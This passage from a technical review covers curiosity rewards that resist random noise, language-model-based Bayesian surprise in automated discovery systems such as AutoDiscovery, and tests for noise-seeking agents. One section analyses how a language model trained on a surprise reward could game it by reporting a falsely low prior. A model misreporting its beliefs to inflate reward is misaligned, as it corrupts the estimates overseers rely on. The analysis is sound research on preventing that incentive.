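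Another approach keeps the old reward for prediction error and subtracts the part that comes from noise. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use one network with two outputs, the expected next observation $\hat\mu$ and its predicted variance $\hat\sigma^2$. For a single measured quantity, the reward is

$$(y-\hat\mu)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2,$$

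where $\eta$ sets how much predicted noise the agent removes. For images, the method combines this quantity over the pixels. If $\eta$ is 1 and the variance prediction is exact, the average reward for weighing the stone is $v$, because the squared error averages $v + s^2$. The agent gets a measure of reducible uncertainty without a posterior or an ensemble.

The subtraction's weakness is that the difference is small compared with the two numbers being subtracted. After 100 readings of the stone, the average reward is 0.01, but individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 1.4. A persistent 1% underestimate of the noise variance would add another 0.01 to every reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may be inexact and that variance predictions are unreliable in unfamiliar places, which is where a curious agent should go.

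The first test of the method used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Rewards based on prediction error stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the new method came to reward both kinds of pair about equally.

They then tested agents in simulated grids of four or six rooms, where one action acted as a television by replacing about half of the next observation with random values. The new method and plain prediction error explored about equally well when the television was absent. When it was present, the prediction-error agents visited far fewer places, while the new agents were almost unaffected. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022), an expanded version of the work, found that ensembles also coped with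 the television in these rooms, but says that in general they "cannot reliably overcome" the attraction of random observations.

The grid tests limited the reward to between 0 and 1 to compensate for overestimates of the noise. This limit brings back some reward for noise. When a single reading has noise variance 1 and the model predicts that variance perfectly, the unlimited reward averages zero, but the limited one averages 0.23 and never fades. Averaging over many independent pixels reduces the effect, which may be why the limit did no visible harm.

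Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested the method in the video games Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, adding an action that replaced the screen with unrelated photographs. With this action available, the method beat three other rewards, including random network distillation, in which the agent trains a network to imitate a fixed random network and earns reward for its errors. Random network distillation avoids predicting what happens next, but each new photograph is unfamiliar and keeps the errors high. Without the photographs, random network distillation did better than the new method. In these games $\eta$ was 2, so correctly predicted noise earned a negative reward. The agents may therefore have learned to avoid the photographs, rather than just stopped seeking them out.

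Their most unusual test used noise already built into a game. In Bank Heist, a getaway car drives through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent using an existing curiosity method learned to go in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. This raised its score because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. With the noise subtracted, the agent covered more of the maze but scored worse, so the game score would have been a misleading measure of exploration, as in Aslanides's grid maze.

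### Rewarding learning progress

Hou and colleagues return to Schmidhuber's 1991 idea of rewarding improvement. In their method, learning progress monitoring, one network predicts the next observation. A second network predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

$$r_t^{i} = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t,$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the current network's mean squared error on the new observation and $g(o_t, a_t)$ is the second network's prediction of the logarithm of the earlier error. Steady noise appears in both terms and cancels, so the agent doesn't need to know how large it is.

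Individual rewards still vary with each random outcome. For a single Gaussian reading, the reward has a standard deviation of about 2.2 even when nothing is left to learn. The variation is much smaller for an image with thousands of independently noisy pixels.

Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain. They prove that, under Gaussian noise and some further assumptions, a reward of this form is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the gain. This lower limit does not guarantee that more information always gives a higher reward. The proof also measures error on the data the model has just learned from, whereas the algorithm measures it on a new observation, where the improvement can be much smaller.

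The next table shows the size of the difference for the stone by comparing the EIG of a reading with the drop that the reading causes in the logarithm of the expected squared error, both in nats.

| Reading | EIG | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| First, noise variance 1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 100th, noise variance 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0001 |
| First, noise variance 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0001 |

When the uncertainty is small compared with the noise, learning progress is roughly four times the square of the EIG. This makes the agent leave noise sooner, but also undervalue slow learning from noisy data. A scientist whose instrument needs thousands of readings to reveal a small effect would see almost no progress from any one reading.

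Learning progress also doesn't distinguish noise from a pattern the network can't yet learn, since the error stays the same in both cases. If the network forgets one room while training on another, the agent can earn reward for relearning the first. And because the agent has no explicit beliefs, it cannot compute the EIG of an untried experiment or leave a nuisance parameter out of the score. Its reward comes from outcomes it has already seen, so it must learn by trial and error where progress is likely. However, the method needs only two networks and no likelihood, and it can measure real improvement even when the agent's model is wrong.

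Hou and colleagues repeated the handwritten-digit test over five runs. The reward for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. With aleatoric mapping agents, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and were unequal until then.

They next used a three-room simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit and ten runs per condition. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from past observations visited the most places, 1,276 on average. The learning-progress method visited the most when one wall displayed random pixels (1,434 places) and when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340).

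A third test used the Mountain Car task. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an extra action that froze the car and returned a random observation. The table shows the percentage of 100 regions that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
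| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 39% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60% |

Learning progress lost the least. With noise, it led the ensemble by six points, which is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points), and the ensemble explored more when there was no noise. The extra action also wasted time whether or not the noise attracted the agent, so the drops do not measure attraction alone. The aleatoric mapping agent did badly even without noise, possibly because its settings did not suit the task.

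Learning progress did best in four of six Atari games where idle actions produced random photographs. In Space Invaders, this noise lowered its score by 3.9%, while the method that did best without noise scored zero. These results and the maze results are the strongest for learning progress because they come from tasks with large images, where estimating a posterior is hard.

### Testing the two kinds of uncertainty separately

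An agent can resist a television for reasons other than measuring uncertainty correctly, such as a penalty for noise, so a more direct test is to compare a network's estimates with a known answer. In a small curve-fitting example, Caron and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks, each predicting an average and a variance, on data whose noise changed along the curve. Predictive entropy followed the noise, while the ensemble's EIG was higher where the networks lacked data.

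Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared estimates from a range of methods with known values of reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Their main standard for reducible uncertainty includes both the spread among plausible predictions and bias, the error that a model's predictions share. Most methods tracked the spread more closely and missed the bias. The two that came closest to the known values both use Gaussian processes, one on top of a neural network.

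Missing the bias can make a curious agent explore too little or too much. If every network in an ensemble makes the same mistake, their predictions agree, and the agent gets no reward for exploring where they are all wrong. If the reward is instead prediction error minus predicted noise, the shared mistake adds to the reward for as long as the networks can't correct it, and the agent can get stuck on a perfectly regular process.

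## Using a language model's beliefs as the measure of surprise

The agents described so far needed a model of each experiment before they could hold beliefs about it. Researchers can ask a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text, whether a hypothesis on almost any subject is true. If it answers "true" at first and "false" after being given a test result, its belief seems to have changed. Some designers of automated research systems now use such changes as a curiosity reward. This lets them score questions for which nobody has written a likelihood, but the system then has no explicit description of how noisy the test was.

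### How AutoDiscovery scores a hypothesis

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe a system that receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes its own hypotheses, tests them by analysing the data, and uses the results to decide what to look at next. For each hypothesis $H$, it works as follows:

1. A language model plans an analysis and states a hypothesis that predicts the result.
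2. The system shows the model only the hypothesis and asks $n$ times whether it is true. The model answers "true" $k_1$ times.
3. The model writes the analysis as a computer program, runs it, corrects errors and summarises the result.
4. The system asks the same question $n$ more times with the result in view. The model answers "true" $k_2$ times.

With the model GPT-4o, $n$ is 30. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random.

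The system then turns the two counts into Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Here the number is $\theta_H$, the probability that the data support the hypothesis:

$$\text{before: } \mathrm{Beta}(1+k_1,\; 1+n-k_1), \qquad \text{after: } \mathrm{Beta}(1+k_1+k_2,\; 1+2n-k_1-k_2).$$

The Bayesian surprise is the divergence from the first distribution to the second. The belief-shift condition also requires the average of $\theta_H$ to move from one side of 0.5 to the other. Starting or ending at exactly 0.5 also counts, if the average has moved. The reward for the hypothesis is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the size of the divergence has no effect on the search.

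The search builds a tree in which each new hypothesis grows out of earlier ones. To decide where to add the next, it scores each branch $H$ by

$$\frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(H_{\text{parent}})}{N(H)}},$$

where $N(H)$ is the number of visits to the branch. The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises. The second favours branches that the search has rarely visited, and $C$ sets its weight.

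### Results on 21 datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four other ways of searching:

- proposing every hypothesis independently;
- following a single chain of hypotheses;
- always extending the most rewarding branch;
- keeping the best eight candidates at each level of the tree.

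AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more hypotheses that counted as surprising under its reward than these baselines did, and it did best on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini as the model, it no longer beat the baseline that always extends the best branch. These comparisons measure how well each search finds such hypotheses, so they cannot show whether this is the right reward to use.

In one study, three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject rated each of more than 500 hypotheses. When the search used Bayesian surprise as its reward, comparing the model's beliefs before and after a result, 67% of the results that surprised the model also surprised the raters. The figure was 21% when the reward was the model's judgment of a hypothesis's usefulness, 15% when it was the model's judgment of how interesting the hypothesis was, and 11% when the system asked the model whether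 it was surprised.

The raters were not necessarily specialists in the subject of the data, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. They stated how strongly they believed it, so "surprise" seems to mean that the analysis contradicted their belief. A badly designed analysis could contradict a correct belief and still count as a success.

### What thirty answers can show

The next table applies the formula to some possible counts with $n = 30$. The values are not results from the experiments.

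| "True" before | "True" after | Average before | Average after | Divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 nats | 0 |
| 16 | 13 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.24 nats | 1 |
| 16 | 30 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 3.98 nats | 0 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 9.86 nats | 1 |

In the first row, the model is equally undecided before and after the analysis, but the divergence is still positive because the formula treats the second set of answers as 30 new observations and narrows the distribution. The belief-shift condition correctly removes this reward. But it also removes the reward in the third row, where the model goes from undecided to certain, and keeps the full reward for the small change in the second row.

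The width of these distributions depends on how many times the system queries the model, not on how much evidence the model has. With 60 queries instead of 30 and the same proportions as in the last row, the divergence would double to 19.9 nats.

The belief-shift condition does not remove all the noise in the answers. Suppose the model has no opinion about a hypothesis and the analysis provides no evidence, so each answer is a fair coin toss both before and after the analysis. The two counts will rarely both be 15, and the average crosses or touches 0.5 often enough to produce a reward about 35% of the time. This is a form of the noisy-television problem in which the randomness comes from the model's own answers. When the model has a firm opinion, such as answering "true" with probability 0.8, chance alone almost never produces a reward.

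### Weak tests and faulty results

In the last row of the table, the model abandons a belief after an analysis that finds no effect. The effect might be absent, or the test might have been too noisy to detect it. The reward is the same in both cases if the model answers "false" every time, because the formula contains only the two counts.

An explicit likelihood would separate the two cases. Suppose an agent gives an effect a probability of 0.8, and the test reports a false effect 5% of the time. The table shows what the agent should conclude when the test finds no effect.

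| Chance that the test detects a real effect | Belief after finding nothing | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.29 nats |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.0002 nats |

The reward for the weak test is over a thousand times smaller. AutoDiscovery can reproduce this difference only if the language model discounts weak results on its own when it answers the second set of questions.

There is little direct evidence on whether it does so. In a February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. Its average belief in the hypothesis was 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the average fell to 0.51, as if its earlier belief had no influence. The Beta formula, which in effect averages the two sets of answers, gave 0.74, and they take this as a reason to use the formula.

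But if the facts on the two sides are equally strong, they cancel, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.96, so both 0.51 and 0.74 are too low. This example involved a single hypothesis with mixed evidence, not a test too weak to find an effect, but it suggests that a model can give far too much weight to what it has just read. The belief-shift condition offers some protection, because averaging a firm belief with evenly divided answers does not normally move it past 0.5. However, the condition does not help if the model treats "no significant effect" as "false".

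Weak tests are a reasonable worry for two other reasons. More of the surprises involved the model giving up a hypothesis than accepting one, and weak tests would lead it to give up more. Also, one published example tested for an interaction between education and brain pathology in 80 donors. The estimate was close to zero, but the software warned that the explanatory variables might overlap too much to separate their effects. Two reviewers who checked 175 hypotheses from one dataset judged about 98% of the analyses valid and faithfully programmed. They checked whether each analysis suited the data and the hypothesis, which does not establish that it had enough data to find an effect.

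The February revision has the model choose among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or decline to comment. An absence of evidence then gives a wide distribution, while conflicting evidence gives a narrow one centred on 0.5. The reward now grows with the change in the average belief. Researchers can also set how much weight new evidence receives, but the setting applies to a whole run, so a strong test gets the same weight as a weak one.

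### Paying again for what is already known

AutoDiscovery asks for the first set of answers without telling the model what the search has already found. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* that the search can therefore earn a reward for the same finding again whenever it tests something that follows from that finding.

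With the lamp from the background section, an agent that returned to even odds before every press would earn 0.193 nats each time and never stop pressing. It would update correctly by Bayes' rule after each flash, but its reward would not fade because the posterior would never become the next prior.

The remedy is to show the model related earlier findings before asking for its first set of answers. Agarwal and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on hypotheses from five datasets, with 200 hypotheses per run. They counted a surprise whenever the average answer moved by at least 0.3. (If 30 true-or-false answers were pure coin tosses before and after, a change that large would occur about 3% of the time, so this threshold is much less sensitive to random answers than the original condition.)

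When the model saw no earlier findings, a run produced an average of 85.1 surprises. Showing it the 25 most similar earlier findings removed a net 31.8 of them, or about 37.5%, which Agarwal and colleagues call spurious. The findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones, equal to 16% of the original number, where they led the model to expect the wrong result. Showing the model every earlier finding removed slightly fewer surprises and used over eight times as much text.

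Human experts found a smaller problem. They judged that earlier findings were informative about 29.5% of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that had surprised the system, and about 25% of the 32 in social science.

Using the updated beliefs in the reward had no consistent effect on how many real surprises the search found. The reward only decides which branch to extend, and the system then picked at random from hypotheses it had already written for that branch. So Agarwal and colleagues changed that choice as well:

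- They skip a hypothesis if earlier findings already move the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
- They prefer hypotheses whose wording is least similar to earlier ones.
- They remove duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

Together, these changes increased the number of surprises by 30.62%, or about 41 per run of 500 hypotheses. When the old search also removed duplicates, the gain was 13.4%. Both comparisons count surprises relative to the updated beliefs, which the new search also uses to filter hypotheses, so the new search has some advantage.

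The filter may make weak tests more harmful. The system shows the model an earlier finding as a hypothesis and a single number for how strongly the evidence supported it, with no sample size or margin of error. If a noisy test misses a real effect, the model may lower its belief in related hypotheses, and the search will skip the tests that could correct the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve to be reconsidered.

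### Who should hold the beliefs

AutoDiscovery uses its reward to guide a search, not to train the language model. If the model were trained on this reward, it could increase the reward by misstating its prior.

Suppose the model predicts that a hypothesis will be confirmed. If it answers "true" 28 times out of 30 before the analysis and 30 times afterwards, it receives no reward. If it answers "true" only twice beforehand, the average moves from 0.09 to 0.53 and it receives the full reward. Under the raw divergence, it would receive 14.6 nats in the second case and 0.6 in the first. This incentive again follows from the formula, and researchers have not observed models acting on it in these systems. A model could learn to answer this way without any intention to deceive, since training strengthens whatever habits of answering bring more reward.

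An obvious remedy is to reward accurate forecasts as well, but a simple calculation shows why that fails. Suppose a test settles a question completely, and the model had given the actual result a probability of $q$. The Bayesian surprise is then $-\log q$. The standard reward for an honest forecast is the logarithmic score, $\log q$. If the designer adds the two with a weight $w$ on the score, the total is

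$$-\log q + w\log q = (w-1)\log q.$$

If the weight $w$ is below 1, the model can increase its reward by reporting a low probability for the result it predicts. If $w$ is 1, the reward is always zero. If $w$ is above 1, the model maximizes its reward by reporting honest probabilities and choosing questions whose answers it can already predict. So no value of $w$ rewards both honest reporting and choosing questions whose answers are uncertain.

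A better arrangement uses one model to propose experiments and another to supply the beliefs. The first may receive the curiosity reward, while the second is either left unchanged or trained only to forecast accurately. Agarwal and colleagues already use different models for the two jobs, with GPT-4o running the analyses and GPT-5-mini supplying the beliefs. If the second model is left unchanged, it still needs a record of earlier findings, or the same result will count as surprising repeatedly.

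A proposing model that is separate from the believer could still inflate the measured surprise, because it writes the hypothesis that the believer reads and the summary of the result. It could word a familiar effect so that it sounds unlikely, or overstate what an analysis found. Tests of whether the believer's answers are coherent can catch some of these cases.

### A language model as the likelihood

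Another option is to ask the language model only for the likelihood, rather than for how much it believes a hypothesis. The general reason, given in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), is that an explicit prior and likelihood let a designer account for measurement noise.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the game of 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. The program asks a language model for a varied list of possible answers, discards any that conflict with the replies so far, and treats the rest as equally likely. For each candidate question, the model gives the probability of "yes" for each remaining item, and the program uses the entropy decomposition to compute the EIG.

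They illustrate the calculation with a game about famous people. The figures are in bits.

| Question | Predictive entropy | Average entropy with the person known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The second question is like tossing the fair coin. Several earlier programs treated the answer as certain once the person is known, so in effect they ranked questions by predictive entropy and would score these two questions similarly. The assumption saves no computation, because both entropies come from the same probabilities.

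Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on animals, celebrities and everyday things, with 100 targets in each category. They also ran versions of the method with one part changed at a time. The table shows each version's success rate, averaged over all models and categories.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71% |
| Predictive entropy in place of EIG | 58% |
| Language model picks from the same candidate questions | 39% |
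| No explicit beliefs or scores | 30% |
| Beliefs taken directly from the language model | 27% |

Subtracting the noise term added 13 points, even in a game where most questions have clear answers. In a second task, the program could ask five questions to learn a person's taste in films. Choosing questions by predictive entropy was no better there than letting the model choose them without this criterion.

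The last row is a reason for caution about systems such as AutoDiscovery. Choudhury and colleagues found that models often suggested answers that conflicted with earlier replies and became too confident too soon. Both problems grew as the game went on. Computing the EIG from such beliefs was slightly worse than not computing it at all. Their method still assumes that the model can accurately estimate how unpredictable each reply is. It kept its advantage when a different language model gave the replies, although real people may be harder to predict.

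### Language models that propose equations

For numerical experiments, ordinary statistical software can compute the likelihood as well. The language model then only suggests equations, and the software fits them and maintains the beliefs.

Early results were discouraging. For *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated environments on problems such as animal growth, the spread of disease and moral choices. Because they wrote the process behind each environment, they could compute the true EIG of every experiment an agent chose and compare it with the best of 100 random experiments. The EIG is a fair standard here because the model used to compute it is correct by construction.

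Models from that time often did better without a description of what the data represented, in some cases because the description led them to make a strong assumption that they did not revise. Letting GPT-4o write and fit statistical models did not reliably help. With only ten observations, it tended to choose equations that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, got better results with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a closer link between the two parts. The language model proposes equations with unknown constants. A numerical engine computes a posterior for the constants and weights each equation by how well it predicted the data, averaged over the prior. It keeps up to 12 equations and picks the experiment with the highest joint EIG:

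$$I(y;\, M, \theta_M) = \underbrace{I(y;\, M)}_{\text{about the equation}} + \underbrace{I(y;\, \theta_M \mid M)}_{\text{about its constants}},$$

where $M$ is the equation and $\theta_M$ its constants. The engine then reports its beliefs and the remaining errors to the language model, which proposes more equations. This lets the system add a missing mechanism, although it has no formal test for rejecting the whole current set.

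To find out which part should do which task, Yuh and colleagues gave every method the same 20 observations and the same 12 equations, one of which was correct. The table covers 217 runs on four sets of simulated problems and reports error relative to direct prediction by the language model.

| Who picks the equation | Who sets the constants | Relative error | Correct equation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
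| No one (direct prediction) | No one | 1.00 | n/a |
| Language model | Language model | 0.61 | 79.3% |
| Language model | Numerical engine | 0.37 | 79.3% |
| Numerical engine | Numerical engine | 0.21 | 84.8% |

The numerical engine cut the error by a factor of almost five, but its advantage in picking the equation was less consistent. On two of the four sets, the language model picked the correct equation more often, in one of them 90% of the time compared with the engine's 79%.

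In a separate comparison, choosing experiments by EIG rather than at random also cut the final error to half on a set of chemistry problems, to less than a fifth on BoxingGym, and to about 1/400 on problems about forces and motion. Joint EIG also beat EPIG, the score aimed at predictions, on the two problem sets where Yuh and colleagues tried both.

Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) divides the work in much the same way, but Yuh and colleagues report that it replaces the EIG with a faster variance-based score. Its tests on BoxingGym leave out the two environments where a language model plays the human participants, because experiments there would reveal the language model's preferences rather than a mechanism.

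An explicit likelihood can still be wrong. Yuh and colleagues' system assumes a fixed type of noise for each task, and the language model cannot propose another. On the chemistry problems, the engine assumed log-normal noise, but the simulator added Gaussian noise in proportion to the signal. On two of the four sets, repeating an experiment returned exactly the same reading, noise included, but the engine treated each repeat as independent. If the stone's scale behaved like this, 100 weighings would reduce the agent's variance from 1 to 0.01, even though only the first taught it anything. The reward would fade, and the agent would be confident in an estimate that still had the full error of one reading.

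An earlier set of runs on the chemistry problems showed signs of overconfidence. In one task, the system's 90% intervals contained the right value 77% of the time when it chose experiments by EIG, compared with 90% when it chose at random. In a harder task, Yuh and colleagues supplied the correct equation, but all 27 fitted intervals for one constant missed its true value of 50. They attribute this to the combination of the prior, the form of the equation, the data and the fitting method. A designer can change any of these and run the fit again, whereas AutoDiscovery's assumptions about noise are implicit in the language model's answers.

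## Testing whether the agent is drawn to noise

An agent can explore well in an environment without noise but fail near a source of it. In the Mountain Car tests by Hou and colleagues, one curiosity method predicted only the features that the agent could influence, which should have made it ignore irrelevant randomness. It covered 90.9% of the regions when there was no noise, but only 12.8% when one of the agent's actions produced random observations. A designer therefore has to test the agent with noise present. The six tests in this section detect different faults, so an agent should pass all of them before anyone relies on its choices.

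### Add a decoy experiment

The most direct test is to add an option that returns pure noise and count how often the agent picks it. The designer gives the agent ten options, including this decoy, and lets it try each about ten times, because some early interest in an unfamiliar source is reasonable. The designer then records the agent's next 200 choices. An agent choosing at random would pick the decoy about 20 times. It would pick it 30 or more times just under 2% of the time, and 40 or more times less than once in 50,000, so 40 picks are clear evidence of attraction. These odds assume independent choices, but a curious agent's choices depend on one another, so the designer should repeat the test several times.

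The agent should model the decoy with the same kinds of unknowns as the other nine options. Its model must not identify the decoy as noise in advance, which the KL agent's model in effect did in Aslanides's maze.

A count near 20 is a good result if all ten sources are equally unfamiliar, since a sound agent needs to learn the decoy's average just as it would need to learn a stone's weight. Even a high count can be harmless. If the other nine options were coins with two heads or two tails, the agent would have nothing more to learn from them after tossing each once, so it would choose the decoy to learn slightly more about its average. The test should therefore include other options that take longer to learn about, and the designer should check the size of the reward as well as the count.

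The next step is to change the decoy's variance and its number of possible outcomes. If the agent picks the decoy more often as its variance rises, the reward probably includes noise, as prediction error does, or the agent is mistaking noise for drift. If the agent picks it more often as the number of possible outcomes rises, the cause may be bias in an EIG estimate that counts simulated outcomes. Prediction error can also rise with the number of outcomes, so the designer should check whether running more simulations removes the effect.

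An agent that never picks the decoy may be avoiding noise altogether. Offering it the earlier pair of coins, one fair and one biased in an unknown direction, tests for this. A good agent will toss the biased coin and leave the fair one alone.

Counting which experiments the agent chooses is more reliable than reading its explanations. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose experiments on seven datasets. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases. But when the models had no statistical tool, how strongly they stated an intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or new their chosen experiments were.

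A decoy does not reveal a missing mechanism. The agent that never read the empty scale could pass this test.

### Repeat one experiment and plot the reward

One test is to have the agent run the same experiment several hundred times and plot the reward against the number of repetitions on log-log axes. For a constant measured with steady, known noise, the EIG after $n$ readings is about $1/(2n)$, so the curve should fall tenfold for each tenfold increase in $n$. Realised Bayesian surprise varies around this line with a standard deviation about 1.4 times its average, and averaging 200 runs reduces the error to about 10%.

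A curve that levels off above zero indicates a noisy-TV failure, unless the quantity is changing. Repeating the test with a noisier source helps find the cause. If the level rises with the noise, the agent may be treating noise as drift. If the level stays the same, the model may contain a new unknown for every reading, or the agent may be returning to its original prior each time.

The reward can also fall too slowly. If it drops only about threefold when $n$ grows tenfold, the agent may be wavering between two equally wrong hypotheses, as it did with the lamp that behaved like a fair coin.

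The designer should plot the reward before any rescaling, because dividing it by a typical recent reward, as VIME does, can hide a decline. A later rise does not always indicate a problem. When Hou and colleagues tested learning progress on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the reward declined as the agent ran out of new places, then jumped when the agent entered an unseen area after about 20 million steps.

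This test shows whether beliefs settle, but not whether they are correct. A scale with a constant offset produces a perfect fading curve.

### Compare predicted and realised gain

EIG is a forecast of average Bayesian surprise, so a designer can check it by dividing the Bayesian surprise from each experiment with a positive EIG by the EIG the agent computed beforehand, then averaging these ratios. If the agent's model of the stone is right, the average over 50 readings should usually lie between 0.6 and 1.4. If the noise is three times what the agent assumes, the average will be nearly 9. An average well below 1 suggests that the agent overestimates the noise or that its EIG estimate is too high.

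Cosmologists use the difference between realised and expected information gain to check whether instruments agree. Seehars, Amara and colleagues introduced this measure in *Information Gains from Cosmic Microwave Background Experiments* (2014) and worked out how much the realised gain should vary by chance when beliefs are Gaussian.

A follow-up paper, *Quantifying Concordance in Cosmology* (Seehars, Grandis and colleagues, 2015), applied the measure to data from the WMAP and Planck satellites, which measured faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists use these data to estimate six parameters of their standard model. The table shows how far the estimates moved, in bits, from one data release to another. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large in the same direction if the data sets were consistent.

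| Comparison | Predicted gain | Realised gain | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMAP to Planck 2013 | 9.6 | 27.3 | 0.002 |
| WMAP to Planck 2015 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 0.07 |
| Planck 2013 to Planck 2015 | 12.0 | 68.4 | 0.00004 |

To locate the problem, Seehars and colleagues rewrote the six parameters as uncorrelated combinations. One combination mainly reflects the strength of the fluctuations in the radiation, and its 2013 Planck value was more than five standard deviations from WMAP's. The Planck team changed its calibration before the 2015 release, and the disagreement with WMAP disappeared. Seehars and colleagues conclude that a calibration error in the 2013 data was the most likely cause.

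Comparing predicted and realised gain cannot reveal an error that leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. For the empty scale, both gains are zero, however large the offset. The comparison can also miss an error that raises both gains, such as treating noise as drift.

### Check how beliefs move

A Bayesian agent cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction on average, because if it expected its probability for a hypothesis to rise, it should have raised that probability already. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

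*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent's starting beliefs predict how those beliefs will change. It measures the agent's beliefs about many questions before and after the agent considers them, then fits a straight line relating the change to the starting belief. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper calls entrenchment. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, a sign of overreaction to new data.

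The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a related identity for a belief $\pi_t$ in a hypothesis that is either true or false:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi_0(1-\pi_0) - \pi_T(1-\pi_T)\bigr].$$

The left side is the expected squared movement of the belief, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is $\pi(1-\pi)$. At each step, the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals $(2\pi_t-1)(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1})$. This difference averages to zero because the expected next belief equals the current one.

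A belief that starts at 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.25, so its expected squared movement cannot total more than 0.25, however much evidence arrives. The first press of the lamp's button moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. The squared movement is 0.09, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. But if the lamp actually turns on at random half the time, the belief keeps swinging, and its squared movement over 100 presses averages about 1.6, more than six times the limit.

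The budget is an average, so a single sequence of beliefs can exceed it by chance. In the 2019 working version, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. A more practical test is to pool many one-step differences between movement and the fall in uncertainty and check whether they average zero. They recommend a total movement of at least 3 for this test, which two runs with the fair lamp would typically produce. When they applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting political events, beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell.

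The test based on this identity misses some problems. The factor $2\pi_t-1$ is zero at 0.5, so the test can't detect errors in updating from exactly that point. An agent that disregards some of the evidence can pass. So can the agent that treats random bits as one fixed sequence, because it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

Random error in measuring the belief causes the opposite problem, because it looks like movement. Suppose a designer estimates a language model's belief from 30 true-or-false answers, and the model's real belief stays at 0.5. Sampling error alone adds an average of 0.017 to the squared movement at each step, so the total reaches the budget of 0.25 in 15 steps. The error also makes the slope in the martingale test negative. The designer can prevent this bias by splitting the starting answers into two groups, using one as the starting belief and the other to calculate the change.

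Published results differ on how language models update their beliefs. He and colleagues found widespread entrenchment when models reasoned about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. Akke and colleagues corrected for measurement error and found instead that every model overreacted to experimental data, most strongly in the first round. The tasks may explain the difference, since the models in Akke's study received new measurements in every round. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models violated the martingale property even on simple simulated data. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. A designer should therefore test the model on the task it will perform.

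### Check the model and the computation

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could have produced the data. To run one, you draw settings of the unknowns from the posterior, simulate a full set of outcomes from each, and compare them with the real outcomes.

The result depends on which statistic the designer compares between the simulated readings and the data. For example, the earlier agent doubled its noise variance to cover the gap between two scales. After 50 readings on each scale, the overall spread of its simulated readings matches the data. But the difference between the two scales' averages is about seven times as large in the data as chance would produce in the simulations. Other useful comparisons include the most extreme reading and the correlation between successive readings.

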